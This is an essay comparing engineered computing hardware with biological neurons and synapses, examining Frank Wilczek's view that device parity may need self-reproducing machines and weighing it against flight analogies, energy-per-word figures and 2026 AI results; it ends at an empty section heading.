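# When Engineered Devices Might Match Neurons and Synapses, and Whether That Needs Self-Reproducing Machines

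## What is being compared, and what counts as a match

The human brain takes up about 1.3 litres, runs on roughly 20 watts, learns throughout life, works around much of its own damage and grows from a single cell. Engineers make computing hardware by entirely different means. Physicists, neuroscientists and chip designers disagree about whether that hardware will come to match the brain, when it might, and whether someone would first have to build machines that reproduce. Much of the disagreement depends on what "match" means. Machines already match people at many of the tasks people do. But nobody has made an artificial part that matches a nerve cell, meaning one that is as small, uses as little energy, has as many connections, changes with use in the same way and can be made as cheaply by the billion.

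### Neurons and synapses

A neuron is a cell specialised for electrical signalling. Its branching arms, the dendrites, receive signals from other neurons, and a long fibre, the axon, carries its own signals away. The cell pumps ions, mostly sodium and potassium, across its membrane to maintain a voltage of 60 to 70 millivolts between inside and outside. Each incoming signal pushes that voltage a little towards or away from a threshold. If the voltage crosses the threshold, it abruptly reverses, and the reversal, called a spike, runs down the axon. A spike lasts only milliseconds and is usually all-or-nothing, so the timing and frequency of spikes carry the information. Describing a neuron as a cell that adds up its inputs and fires is a simplification, because dendrites also combine signals in ways other than simple addition.

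At the end of the axon, the spike reaches a synapse, the junction with the next cell. Most synapses are chemical. The axon's tip releases molecules called neurotransmitters, which drift across a narrow gap and act on the receiving cell, often at a small knob on the dendrite called a spine. About four synapses in five excite the receiving neuron, and the rest inhibit it. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025), a review of brains and AI hardware, stresses that chance affects every step, so two identical spikes can deliver different amounts of transmitter.

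The same synapse that transmits a signal also stores how strongly that signal affects the next neuron. With use, spines grow or shrink, the amount of transmitter changes, and whole connections form or disappear. Neuroscientists call such lasting changes plasticity, and most think long-term memory is stored in them.

### Transistors and memory cells

A transistor is a switch without moving parts. Voltage on one terminal, the gate, controls whether current flows between two other terminals. In ordinary digital use, the transistor doesn't store past signals, so storing even one bit takes extra parts. Static memory (SRAM) uses six transistors per bit, wired in a loop that holds its state while the power is on. Dynamic memory (DRAM) uses one transistor and a tiny store of charge per bit. The charge leaks, so the chip has to keep rewriting the data. DRAM is slower than SRAM but fits more bits in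 the same area.

In an AI system the counterpart of a synapse is a number, called a weight, stored in cells like these. Developers have reduced weights to as few as 4 bits, but even a 4-bit weight takes 24 transistors to store in SRAM, and other circuits do the arithmetic. The processor fetches the weights, multiplies each by an incoming value, adds up the products and passes the sum through a function that stands in for the neuron's response. On most digital chips, the neuron is a set of instructions rather than a physical device. The processor running those instructions goes through billions of clock cycles a second, whereas a biological neuron fires at most about a thousand times a second.

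Unlike synapses, weights are moved from place to place, which takes energy and time. Being able to move them also lets engineers copy a trained network perfectly and send it anywhere, which nobody can do with a brain.

### The figures for the brain

The usual count of 86 billion neurons in the human brain comes from a 2009 study of four male brains, whose statistics Goriely (2024) re-examined in *Eighty-six billion and counting*. The four counts averaged 86.1 billion, with a standard deviation of 8.1 billion. Because the sample is so small, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true average is wide, from about 73 to 99 billion. A second team applied the same method to the brains of five elderly women and got 67 billion, with a range of 61 to 73 billion. The women were older and had lighter brains, and each laboratory may have made errors, but Goriely found no clear explanation for the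 gap.

This hardly matters for a comparison with machines, since the extremes differ by a factor of only 1.6. The synapse count is less certain. Olin-Ammentorp gives a range of 10^14 to 10^15, with a median of about 6,000 synapses per neuron. The low end looks too low, because *Unraveling Brain Microcircuits, Dendritic Spines, and Synaptic Processing Using Multiple Complementary Approaches* puts about 10^14 spines in the cerebral cortex alone, on some 16 billion neurons, which would leave no synapses for the other 70 billion neurons. Those two cortical figures also give about 6,000 per neuron, in line with Olin-Ammentorp's median. Individual neurons can differ widely from the average. One pyramidal neuron, the main excitatory type in the cortex, can form around 30,000 synapses.

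The 20-watt figure is also a round number. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* gives a range of 15 to 25 watts, and *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* uses 15 watts.

A neuron in the human brain fires about 0.7 times a second on average. With 6,000 synapses delivering signals at that rate, it receives about 4,200 signals a second. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting neuro-inspired dynamic sparsity for energy-efficient intelligent perception*, used a different method and arrived at about one spike a second. They assumed 10^11 neurons with 10^4 synapses each, and 10^-14 joules for one signal at one synapse, then calculated the firing rate that would use 10 watts. Their inputs are round powers of ten, so the close agreement is partly luck. The calculation still shows why the rate cannot be much higher, because the same brain would need 100 watts at ten spikes a second.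 Firing rates also vary widely around the average. Levenstein and Okun (2022), in *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking*, describe a few highly active neurons among a great many that seldom fire.

### Two kinds of parity

Functional parity means that a machine does the tasks a brain does, whatever the machine is made of. Olin-Ammentorp uses the old comparison with flight. An airliner without feathers carries hundreds of people across the Pacific, which no bird can do, but until drones, no aircraft could do a carrier pigeon's job of delivering one small parcel. Machines likewise reach functional parity one task at a time, and a machine can be far ahead on one task and unable to do another. Language models already converse, summarise and write program code, and by Olin-Ammentorp's estimate they use less energy per word than a person does. But they learn in a separate and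 expensive training phase, while a brain can use a new experience immediately.

Device parity is a claim about parts. An artificial neuron or synapse reaches it by equalling the biological one in all of these respects together:

- It is as small. A neuron measures some tens of micrometres, and in mouse cortex a synapse has about one cubic micrometre to itself.
- It uses as little energy, so that a full set of parts could run on something like 20 watts.
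- It has as many connections, which for a neuron means thousands.
- It changes with use, in place, while it is working.
- It tolerates faults. Neurons that lose or gain inputs through damage or growth can settle back to their usual level of activity, and the network as a whole copes with synapses that transmit unreliably.
- Someone can make it cheaply in enormous numbers, since one brain's worth is 86 billion neurons and at least 10^14 synapses.

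Brain emulation researchers make a similar but not identical distinction. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) call a model a simulation if it gives the same outputs as the brain, and an emulation if it also produces them through the same internal causes. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may imitate the writer's style well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up. An emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. Simulation is close to functional parity, but emulation is not the same as device parity, because its definition puts no limit on size or power. A faithful emulation that filled a warehouse with processors would meet that definition but fail every item on the list above that concerns the hardware's size or power use.

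A device has to match every property at once, because the properties trade off against one another and speed is the easiest one for silicon to achieve. A part that is ten times too big therefore does not count as a match, even if it is a million times faster than it needs to be. Silicon's speed advantage is also easy to exaggerate. In *Ecology of Intelligence*, a talk on the future of mind, the physicist Frank Wilczek (2019) compared a transistor's 10 billion operations a second with the 40 or so images a second at which people stop noticing that a film is a series of stills, and put the ratio at a billion or more. The correct ratio is 250 million, and it compares a single switch with a whole person's eyesight. The transistor's rate is about ten million times a neuron's top firing rate.

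BrainScaleS shows what such a lead makes possible. It is a neuromorphic system, meaning that it computes with neurons and synapses and communicates by spikes (Podobas, 2026, *Syn2Logic*). Its neurons are physical circuits on a silicon wafer 20 centimetres across, and according to *Synapse Loss Estimation for the BrainScaleS Wafer-scale Neuromorphic System* (2026) they run 10,000 times faster than biological ones. Each has 224 incoming synapses, compared with about 6,000 for a neuron in the brain. Up to 64 neuron circuits can be joined into one large neuron with 14,336 inputs, but each of the wafer's 384 chips has only 512 circuits. With neurons of that size, a chip holds eight and the whole wafer about 3,000. Without any joining, the wafer holds just under 200,000 neurons, as many as fit into roughly three cubic millimetres of human brain. The wafer is made in a chip factory, like any other,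 using an old and coarse process. A newer process would shrink the circuits, but giving each neuron more connections would still mean having fewer neurons.

A device can have fewer circuits than a brain has neurons if each circuit is fast enough to simulate many neurons in turn. This is called time-multiplexing, and ordinary AI chips work this way. But the connection strengths must still be stored, and 10^14 of them need a great deal of memory that the processor can reach quickly. Zanichelli and colleagues report that memory capacity and the links between processors now limit simulations of mammalian brains more than raw processing power does.

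Engineers can also win on size. In 2025 Mario Lanza's team at the National University of Singapore showed that one standard silicon transistor, operated in an unusual way, can behave like a neuron or a synapse. The method uses impact ionisation, which chip designers had treated as a cause of transistor failure, to give the transistor a resistance that persists. The team's own paper, *Single-transistor-based electronic neurons and synapses*, reports that this held up for more than 100,000 cycles. Using one transistor instead of SRAM's six saves space, but doesn't by itself solve the problem of wiring each neuron to thousands of others.

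### Where reproduction comes in

Self-reproduction enters the argument because of the last item on the list, cheap manufacture in huge numbers. Here it means that a physical machine builds another machine of its own kind that can also reproduce. Copying a file does not qualify, because the copy needs a computer that the file did not make. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise emphasizes "self", meaning that the system can make its copy independently of anything else. Closure is the share of its parts, materials, energy and information that a reproducing system supplies for itself.

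Cells routinely multiply exponentially. A single cell that doubled 37 times would leave more descendants than the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain, although a real brain does not grow by such regular doubling. Wilczek regards this ability as the deepest difference between the two kinds of hardware, since current engineering has no sophisticated units that can do the same.

Chips are at the other extreme. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) uses the term "vitamin parts" for the items that a nearly self-sufficient machine would still have to get from outside. It quotes an assessment that microelectronics tops everyone's list of such parts, because making a few ounces of chips takes many tons of equipment. That equipment is also extremely hard to make. According to the University of Illinois course text *Computer creation and supply chains*, the Dutch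 company ASML took more than 30 years to get from the concept of its most advanced chip-printing machines to working models at commercial scale, and no rival looks close to competing.

Making parts in large numbers does not necessarily require self-reproduction. A chip factory prints transistors side by side, and one large processor already has tens of billions of them, about as many as the brain has neurons. Experts disagree about whether printing can also produce parts with thousands of adjustable connections each, in three dimensions and at an affordable price. Wilczek thinks that engineers lack the base they need to overtake human intelligence, that the crossover will take "decades, if not centuries", and that engineers have yet to learn how to make and connect units as biology does. Others see no need for machines to resemble brains. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain,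 and That’s OK*, the neuroscientist Thomas Naselaris describes work on AI as "discovering new routes to intelligence". A third group wants to copy nerve cells more closely in circuits and algorithms, or to use the cells themselves, as Mattia Gazzola's team at the University of Illinois is doing by attaching living neurons to electronic components.

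## The view that matching biology will take decades or centuries

Wilczek, who shared the 2004 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on the strong nuclear force, treats the brain as matter like any other. He believes engineers could in principle build something that does everything a brain does, but that they are nowhere near doing it. After his 2019 talk, the physicist Seth Lloyd asked whether his main point was that this would happen, but slowly, and Wilczek said yes.

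His case comes down to these premises:

- Minds arise from matter, and physicists know the laws of ordinary matter well enough for any engineering purpose. Brains therefore prove that devices with a brain's abilities are possible.
- Machines already lead brains in speed, error correction, modularity and the ability to run without rest.
- Brains lead in compactness, self-repair and senses that suit their surroundings, but engineers can see how to catch up in all of these.
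- Brains also lead in the number of connections per unit and in how the units come into being, through self-reproduction and exponential growth. Engineers have nothing comparable.
- Machines will not overtake human intelligence until engineers have something comparable.

Wilczek never quite states the last premise, but his conclusion does not follow without it.

### The brain as an existence proof

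Physicists have tested the laws of matter under conditions far more extreme than the mild temperatures and densities inside a skull. Wilczek therefore thinks undiscovered physics could not affect how a neuron works. In *Physics in 100 Years* (2015), he adds that biologists already understand metabolism and reproduction, in broad terms, as molecular processes. He expects them to understand memory, motivation and emotion in the same way within a century. The biologist Francis Crick called the idea that these too are molecular processes the "Astonishing Hypothesis".

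If Crick was right, a brain is one arrangement of ordinary matter, and engineers could in principle make others that do the same things. In his essay *Three Observations on Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Wilczek concluded that natural and artificial intelligence differ only in how they are made, though he immediately admitted that "only" was "doing some heavy lifting". MIT News similarly quotes Max Tegmark, another MIT physicist, as saying that no law of physics prevents people from building machines more intelligent than themselves.

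Many people doubt that physics covers everything about minds. *Consciousness and Downward Causation* (2016), a post on the blog Preposterous Universe, describes one of their arguments. They can imagine a collection of atoms that behaves exactly like a person but has no inner experience, so they conclude that a purely physical description leaves experience out. Even if they are right, this doesn't affect functional parity or device parity, because the imagined creature talks and remembers as people do, and its neurons work the same way. A mental ability that didn't depend on physical events in the body would threaten Wilczek's premise, but nobody has ever found one, as he points out in a 2019 essay that bobmorris.biz excerpts in *Frank Wilczek’s simple answer to three contentious questions about AI*.

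The brain is also a better existence proof than most. The Sun proves that nuclear fusion can release energy steadily, but only in an object the size of a star. A brain proves that matter can compute, learn and repair itself within 1.3 litres and on 20 watts, so physics must allow parts that small and efficient. But it doesn't show engineers how to make such parts, or how long it would take to find a method. So far, only organisms have made them, by growing them to a design that took hundreds of millions of years to evolve.

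The shortest version of the argument leaves out this gap. According to bobmorris.biz's summary of the 2019 essay, Wilczek argues that because mind emerges from matter, it emerges from processes people understand and can reproduce artificially. But a physicist can know every law that governs a neuron and still be unable to make one. Paul Dirac described a similar difficulty in 1929, when he wrote that physicists knew the laws behind all of chemistry but could not solve the resulting equations. Wilczek quotes Dirac with approval and expects faster computers to keep reducing the difficulty. In *Power Over Nature*, a brief statement for the website Edge, the only two limits on engineering he names are imagination and the ability to calculate what the laws imply.

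That list leaves out manufacturing, which is the main obstacle in the 2019 talk. Wilczek told the same audience that replicating a brain's function was a thought experiment and "not practical at all". Neil Gershenfeld, also at MIT, described microscopes that scan slices of mouse brain finely enough to trace every synapse. Wilczek replied that this was very far from having a working brain, or even a working segment of one.

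Wilczek wants computers that are three-dimensional and self-repairing but keep the density, speed and scalability of semiconductors, and he sees "no clear barrier" to building them. He may be right, but a second gap in the argument is that brains are slow, so they are not evidence that such computers can be built. No known object, living or manufactured, combines a brain's structure with a transistor's speed. Heat alone could make the combination difficult, since switches packed into a solid block can lose heat only through its surface and produce more heat the faster they run.

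### What engineers can reach soon, and what they cannot

Wilczek lists speed first among the advantages of machines. Their lead is enormous by any measure, though his comparison with film frames overstated it. The mistake doesn't help his conclusion, because he was listing reasons to expect machines to do well.

His other examples are less open to dispute. Digital machines correct their own errors and can download large amounts of information automatically. Because people designed them, their architecture is known and modular, so an engineer who wants a machine to see ultraviolet light can plug in an ultraviolet camera. Machines need no care or feeding, and they don't die. Given these advantages, Wilczek said, it was "almost paradoxical" that they weren't doing better. He didn't think lack of interest could explain it, since consumers want help and advantages over one another, armies want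 soldiers, and anyone exploring space would rather send something sturdier than a human body. He concluded that machines still lacked something important that brains have.

He did not think compactness or self-repair was the main obstacle, and he saw "clear ways forward" on both. Brains use all three dimensions while chips are nearly flat, but engineers already know some ways to stack circuits. Chips are also delicate, come from expensive clean rooms and often need restarting after an error, but engineers know some ways to work around defects. Senses are easier still to match. Human colour vision reduces the whole visible spectrum to three crude averages and ignores polarisation, and an ordinary phone already takes better pictures than the eye does.

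Wilczek saw connectivity and development as the important differences between engineered devices and the brain. He estimated that each unit has perhaps a hundred connections in semiconductor technology and thousands in the brain. He considered this gap, together with the lack of engineered units that reproduce, large enough to be a difference in kind. He called for a new form of engineering to close it and complained that few people were pursuing it. His long timescale therefore partly reflects how little effort he saw, and more effort could shorten it.

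The figures for connections do not by themselves support a wait of centuries. A neuron has about 6,000 synapses, which is 60 times a hundred connections, and six doublings would more than close that gap. In a shorter magazine version of his predictions, also called *Physics in 100 years* (2016), Wilczek counts 25 doublings of speed and density in the history of computer chips, which multiply to more than 30 million. To argue that closing the gap in connections will take centuries, he would need a reason why connections cannot multiply as transistors did. One possible reason is that a flat chip has little room for wires, but Wilczek expects engineers to build in three dimensions fairly soon, which would make more room. Part of what he calls a qualitative lead should then shrink along with the leads he considers temporary.

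Wilczek has a stronger case on self-reproduction, because engineers have no self-reproducing units to improve on and so no trend to extrapolate. But it's less clear that they need such units, since chip factories already print transistors by the billion. The lack of self-reproducing parts would keep devices from matching neurons and synapses only if neither printing nor any other kind of manufacturing can supply the connections at an affordable price. Wilczek contrasts growing parts with manufacturing them but doesn't show that manufacturing will fail.

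### The predictions for 2115 and the column of 2021

In the 2015 paper, Wilczek predicts that within a hundred years engineers will develop capable three-dimensional computers that tolerate faults and repair themselves. He also predicts machines that assemble themselves, reproduce and are "autonomously creative", with designs that take both ideas and physical modules from biology. He then combines the two predictions and imagines projects in which machines build other sophisticated machines, including "titanic computers", from crude raw materials with very little human supervision.

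The mention of physical modules makes the prediction about reproduction easier to fulfil. Engineers who could use a cell's own molecular machinery as a component would not have to invent a replacement. But such a hybrid would provide little evidence about whether they could make an equally good part from silicon.

The list of predictions is more informative than the date. Brown University had asked him to speak about the next 250 years of physics, to mark its own 250th anniversary. He decided that this was beyond him, and probably beyond anyone, so he cut the period to 100 years. The year 2115 therefore comes from the occasion and a round number, not from the state of engineering. He said that he wasn't aiming for accuracy, called the exercise "disciplined imagination", and looked for places where current practice is weak and technical ability is growing. That is a sensible way to decide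 what to work on, but it involves no rate of progress, so it gives no grounds for preferring 2115 to 2060 or 2200.

His predictions about physics offer little help in judging his predictions about computers. He expected scientists to observe gravitational waves, and they announced the first detection less than a year later. He also expected them to find supersymmetric particles, the heavier partners that some theories give to every known particle. No experiment has found any, though the forecast has nearly ninety years left. In *Frank Wilczek in Conversation*, an interview with Panos Charitos, he says he is surprised and a little disappointed that the particles related to the Higgs boson have turned out to be so simple, at least so far, but he still thinks there is circumstantial evidence for supersymmetry.

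Six years after the paper, Wilczek returned to self-reproduction in a newspaper column, "The Road to Self-Reproducing Machines" (2 September 2021, according to his list of *Publications in the Wall Street Journal*). He is more hopeful there. He argues that artificial neural networks, though inspired by nervous systems, miss the deepest feature of biology, which is that cells and organisms reproduce with small variations. He thinks engineers could in principle use 3D printers and computers to elaborate on the mathematician John von Neumann's design for a machine that copies itself. He concedes that a version made from off-the-shelf parts would be "unwieldy and inefficient" (a copy of the column circulating online omits this sentence), but he expects the idea to become more practical as scientists learn to make molecular machines from plans encoded in DNA. He adds that von Neumann's early computer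 designs, from the vacuum-tube era, were also ahead of the technology of their time.

The column gives no date, and Wilczek does not discuss when machines might overtake people. The word "soon" appears only in the summary line above his name, and newspaper editors usually write those lines. In 2019 he had treated self-reproduction as far beyond existing engineering. By 2021 he was more optimistic about that route and could describe a clumsy first version and a way to improve it, but he had not shortened the timetable.

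### From devices to intelligence

Wilczek estimated that it will take "decades, if not centuries" for machines to outstrip human intelligence. He based this on the hardware, saying that the "engineering substrate just isn't there", but he did not give a date for an artificial part that matches a neuron. Someone can agree with him about the hardware and still expect machines to overtake people soon.

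Wilczek's best reason for tying the two together is his account of how people learn. A growing brain produces a vast stock of neurons and connections, and experience then reinforces some connections and removes others. On this account, growth supplies the connections that learning works on, so a machine that starts with fewer has less to work with. Wilczek acknowledged that artificial networks use a similar method and that it had proved very powerful, but he said that biological networks were bigger, better connected and interacted more closely with the world. He thought AI most lacked the ability to learn directly from the world. Such learning may look slow and inefficient, he said, but it is worth it because it takes in so much information.

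None of this requires parts that match neurons. Engineers can build a bigger network by buying more chips, and time-multiplexing lets one fast circuit do the work of many slow units. Wilczek's premise about speed therefore weakens his conclusion about intelligence. A machine can also learn from cameras, sensors and written records without any grown components. Wilczek himself said that an intelligent machine would need to sense its surroundings, but that its skin need not be flesh. Since 2019, developers have built AI that matches or surpasses people in many kinds of intellectual work, using chips from ordinary factories.

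Wilczek has not always tied intelligence to hardware either. *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), a newspaper article he signed with Hawking, Russell and Tegmark, warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be "our worst mistake in history". That warning is compatible with a wait of decades, since people can prepare for something distant. In the 2016 article Wilczek went further and predicted that within 100 years computers would become the colleagues of physicists and ultimately their successors. He wrote that computers at that point were poorly motivated and lacked curiosity, called these shortcomings curable, and didn't mention a shortage of connections. In the interview with Charitos, after the release of ChatGPT, he says that he uses the program every day and that the limits of current AI are not inherent. He is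 waiting for a machine that could invent chess instead of merely playing it, a milestone that a machine could reach on any hardware.

Wilczek's claim about devices still stands, because a program that outperforms physicists doesn't show that anyone can make a part as small, energy-efficient and well connected as a neuron. But such a program could affect the timetable. In *Power Over Nature*, Wilczek describes a cycle in which a better understanding of matter leads to better computers, which in turn allow better calculations about matter. In 2019 he assumed that the hardware would have to come before the intelligence. If the intelligence comes first, machines can do much of the work of designing the devices, and an estimate that assumes only human engineers may be too long.

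## The view that machines need not be built like brains

Wilczek expected a long wait for machine intelligence because engineers lacked parts like the brain's. Many people reject this reasoning, most often by comparing machine intelligence to flight. They think functional parity can come well before device parity, or without it, because a machine only has to do the job.

### Aircraft and birds

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, a January 2021 essay on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website, asks what a sensible person in the late 1800s should have predicted about flying machines. Kokotajlo argues that the real constraint was engine power per kilogram. He and an assistant collected figures for engines of the period and found that the first aeroplane flew at about the time engines caught up with bird muscle. A sceptic could have correctly pointed out that no machine flapped,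 steered through gusts, soared for miles without effort or regrew lost feathers as birds do, but lacking these abilities did not delay the aeroplane. With a strong enough engine even a crude design will fly, so inventors need fewer insights. Kokotajlo thinks the size of the network and the amount of training matter in AI the way engine power did in flight.

Kokotajlo's second argument is more damaging to Wilczek's case. Evolution tends to produce bodies that are compact, efficient and hard to understand, whether or not the task requires it. A brain ten times bigger would need ten times the energy and would have trouble getting through the birth canal. Natural selection would therefore favour a small, intricate brain even if a big, simple one could think just as well. If so, the brain's efficiency is almost no evidence about how hard it is to build a thinking machine. Kokotajlo says that anyone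 who expects a long wait because of some property of the brain has to show that machines need that property and that engineers won't get it soon. Wilczek did not show that a machine needs the brain's connections, or its growth by self-reproduction, to think.

The history of aircraft also shows that a machine can work before it is efficient. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) multiplies each flyer's mass by the distance it travels per joule. A wandering albatross scores about 2.2 kilogram-metres per joule. The Wright Flyer flew with a score of 0.042, some fifty times worse. A Boeing 747 reaches 0.61, and the Zephyr S, a solar-powered Airbus, reaches about 112, which is fifty times better than the albatross. Engineers still lag behind nature at moving tiny things. If only distance counts and not mass, a monarch butterfly goes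 more than 200 times as far on a joule as the Zephyr.

People who use the analogy admit this limit. Birds still fill niches that aircraft don't, and Olin-Ammentorp, who used the carrier pigeon example, compares today's large language models to a Boeing 747, which hardly any individual could afford. But the forum post *brains planes blimps and algorithms* points out that the Wright brothers studied birds for a long time and that their aircraft, unlike a blimp, had wings. Kokotajlo would answer that insight decided who flew first but not in which decade. He also calls flight weak evidence because it is a single case, and he would like to know whether it was typical.

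### What AI on ordinary chips does in 2026

Olin-Ammentorp wrote in 2025 that people could still perform every task AI could, only more slowly and with less information available. That claim is now hard to maintain. Mathematicians had been trying since 1859 to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof in 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independently written programs had checked the result. Two of those programs have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof.

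Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, writes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Alpöge found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. People could confirm that the proof was right long before they could follow it. Rubinstein ran his own checks and is writing a guide for human readers, also with AI's help. His draft of 22 November ran to 265 pages and still relied on thirteen statements that it did not prove outright.

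In September OpenAI also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and wrote out its results in full in Lean, the blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported. In physics, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) had experts re-grade six sets of test problems and found mistakes in all six, including wrong reference answers. After the experts corrected for these mistakes, the model GPT-5.6-Sol solved more than 90 per cent of the problems in every set when it had four tries at each problem.

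No part of the hardware behind these results matches a neuron. The kind of hardware that Wilczek called missing in his 2019 talk is still missing, yet a machine has helped to settle a question that mathematicians had failed to settle for more than 160 years. His inference from hardware to intelligence therefore fails. His date could still be right if outstripping human intelligence means beating people at everything, but it would need a different argument. Wilczek also said in the talk that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, had done at least as much for AI as clever algorithms. He was right that hardware mattered, but AI got this far by using more hardware of the ordinary kind.

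Some neuroscientists were also too pessimistic. In April 2025, Quanta Magazine quoted Srikanth Ramaswamy, who runs a neural circuits laboratory at Newcastle University, as saying that artificial networks have "no way to reason" like a human brain. They may still not reason as a brain does, but they can produce proofs, which is all that functional parity requires.

### Energy per word

The brain runs on about 20 watts, while a data-centre processor draws hundreds. Olin-Ammentorp objects that this comparison ignores how much work each one does. People converse at about 200 words a minute, and a 20-watt brain uses 1,200 joules in a minute, or about 6 joules per word. The figure ranges from 12 joules for a slow talker at 100 words a minute to 4 for a fast one at 300.

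Olin-Ammentorp took published measurements for twelve language models running on standard Nvidia processors and found that they used clearly less energy per word than a person does. Language models produce text in pieces called tokens, and he assumed two tokens per word.

Newer measurements give a similar result. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, tested 46 models on two generations of Nvidia processors. One model, Qwen 3 32B, which has 32 billion weights, used 0.151 joules per token in ordinary conversation, or about 0.3 joules per word, a twentieth of the human figure. The measurement covers only the processors, which account for 50 to 70 per cent of a data centre's power, so the total is nearer half a joule per word. Ramaswamy told Quanta that no neural network could ever run on 20 watts. A processor running a model like this one draws far more, but it serves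 hundreds of people at once, and at speaking pace each conversation's share of its power is about one watt.

The comparison gets closer when a model reasons at length before it answers. Qwen wrote about 7,000 tokens per problem, most of which a user would never need to read, and used 2,192 joules per response, compared with 95 in conversation. At 6 joules a word, that energy would produce 365 spoken words. If the final answer is shorter than that, the model has used more energy per useful word than a person talking. But people also think before they answer hard questions, and 2,192 joules runs a brain for less than two minutes. Some of the model's reasoning is also wasted, since *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) found that accuracy can stop improving while the model keeps generating tokens.

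It is debatable whether all of the brain's energy use should be counted toward speech. While someone talks, the brain is also seeing, hearing, keeping the body upright and regulating its temperature. Olin-Ammentorp includes the energy for all of this because a person can't switch these functions off. That is reasonable if the question is how much energy it takes to have a person do the job. By the same logic, though, the rest of the body should count too, and at about 100 watts for the whole body, each word takes 30 joules.

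The answer changes if the question is how good the brain's parts are, because then only the tissue involved in the task should count. If speech and the thinking behind it took a tenth of the brain's power, each word would use 0.6 joules, about the same as a word from Qwen in a data centre, and the machine would no longer be more efficient. So the 6-joule figure supports a claim about functional parity but is little use for judging device parity, which operations per watt measure better. The figure also leaves out the energy used in learning, on which people and machines differ far more.

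### One load of weights, many users

The machine's low figure depends on batching, which means handling many users' requests together. To produce a token, a processor has to read the model's weights from memory. A model with 10 billion 8-bit weights takes up 10 gigabytes, but the fast memory next to the arithmetic circuits of an H100, a widely used Nvidia processor, holds only tens of megabytes. The weights therefore have to stream in from slower memory each time, which takes about three milliseconds at the H100's top rate of 3.3 terabytes a second. Reading the weights once produces only one token if one person is waiting, but if a hundred people are waiting, the processor can use each weight a hundred times as it arrives and produce a hundred tokens.

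Olin-Ammentorp describes this with a simple formula. If *b* users share a batch, then

energy per token ≈ *m* + *k*/*b*

where *k* is the energy for loading the weights and *m* is the energy for each user's own calculations. In a large batch the loading cost almost vanishes. With one user, that user pays all of it.

Chung and colleagues found that larger batches cut the energy per token by a factor of three to five. Batches can't grow forever, because larger ones make each user wait longer for the next token and the processor must store every conversation in progress. Qwen could serve 512 conversations at once but only 128 long reasoning problems.

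Language models lose their energy advantage over people when they run in small batches. *LLM Inference Should Be Evaluated as Energy-to-Token Production* (2026) gathers figures for models with about 65 billion weights, which use about 3.5 joules per token when serving eight users. That is about 7 joules per word, slightly more than a person uses. By Olin-Ammentorp's formula, serving a single user would take between one and eight times as much energy per word. These figures are only a rough guide because they come from separate sources and different set-ups.

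A robot working alone in a field or a collapsed building has only one stream of experience, with no other stream to share its weights with. A brain always has only one stream too, yet it runs on 20 watts with many more connection strengths than any processor's memory can hold. It never has to fetch them, because each one stays in the synapse that uses it. This is the clearest case in which the way brains are built gives them an advantage that affects the job itself.

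Engineers can reduce the problem without imitating neurons. A lone machine can use a smaller model, or one that activates only part of its weights for each token. Chung and colleagues found that a model of the second type, which uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion weights at a time, needed 3.56 times less energy per token than Qwen 3 32B. Storing the weights in fewer bits also leaves less data to load. In the 65-billion-weight figures, 4-bit storage cut the energy to about 1.2 joules per token. But using fewer bits doesn't always save energy. When Chung and colleagues compared 8-bit and 16-bit versions of the same models in batches of 8 to 16, the 8-bit versions used more energy every time. The easiest fix is a radio link to a data centre, which can process the robot's requests in batches with those of other users. That works for a delivery robot in a city, but not where there is no signal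 or where the robot can't wait for a reply.

### Easy questions that machines get wrong

A brain does more than prove theorems and chat, so the claim that machines are approaching functional parity also depends on how well they do simple things. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try, but they answered all four variants correctly, four times each, in an average of only 86 per cent of the groups.

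Some drop is inevitable, since small error rates add up. A model that was right 99 per cent of the time, with its errors scattered at random, would get all sixteen tries right only 85 per cent of the time. People would lose marks too. Kelly and colleagues had four people answer one question from each group, and the people scored 90.8 per cent, below the best models. Nobody gave people the sixteen-fold version, so the 86 per cent does not show that models are less consistent than humans. The selection also favoured people, because the team kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong and at least three of the four people had got right.

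Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the models' wrong answers. Most of these errors came from miscounting objects or misjudging positions and directions. People were best at the visual questions and worst at the mathematical ones, and the models were the other way round. Extra reasoning barely improved the models' performance on visual tasks. When the team reduced the reasoning of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, its score for full consistency fell by 42 points on mathematical tasks and by 3 on visual ones.

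*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) found a much wider gap on harder visual puzzles, such as counting tangled loops or connected shapes. The best of six models solved 9 out of 85 (11 per cent), while three people averaged 96 per cent. Those models were older than the leaders in Humanity's First Exam, and three people are a small sample, but no plausible correction would close a gap that size, so in July 2026 people were still better at looking carefully at pictures.

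This is good evidence that functional parity is incomplete, but much weaker evidence that machines need neuron-like parts. The models in Kelly and colleagues' test all run on conventional digital hardware, yet they differ enormously in how well they see. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was fully consistent on 90 per cent of the visual groups, and Claude Haiku 5.5 on 26 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Fable rose from 31 to 62 per cent between versions 5.1 and 5.2. Developers are evidently still improving machine vision by changing the models, and until that stops working there is little reason to attribute the remaining errors to the hardware.

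### Ganguli's three gaps

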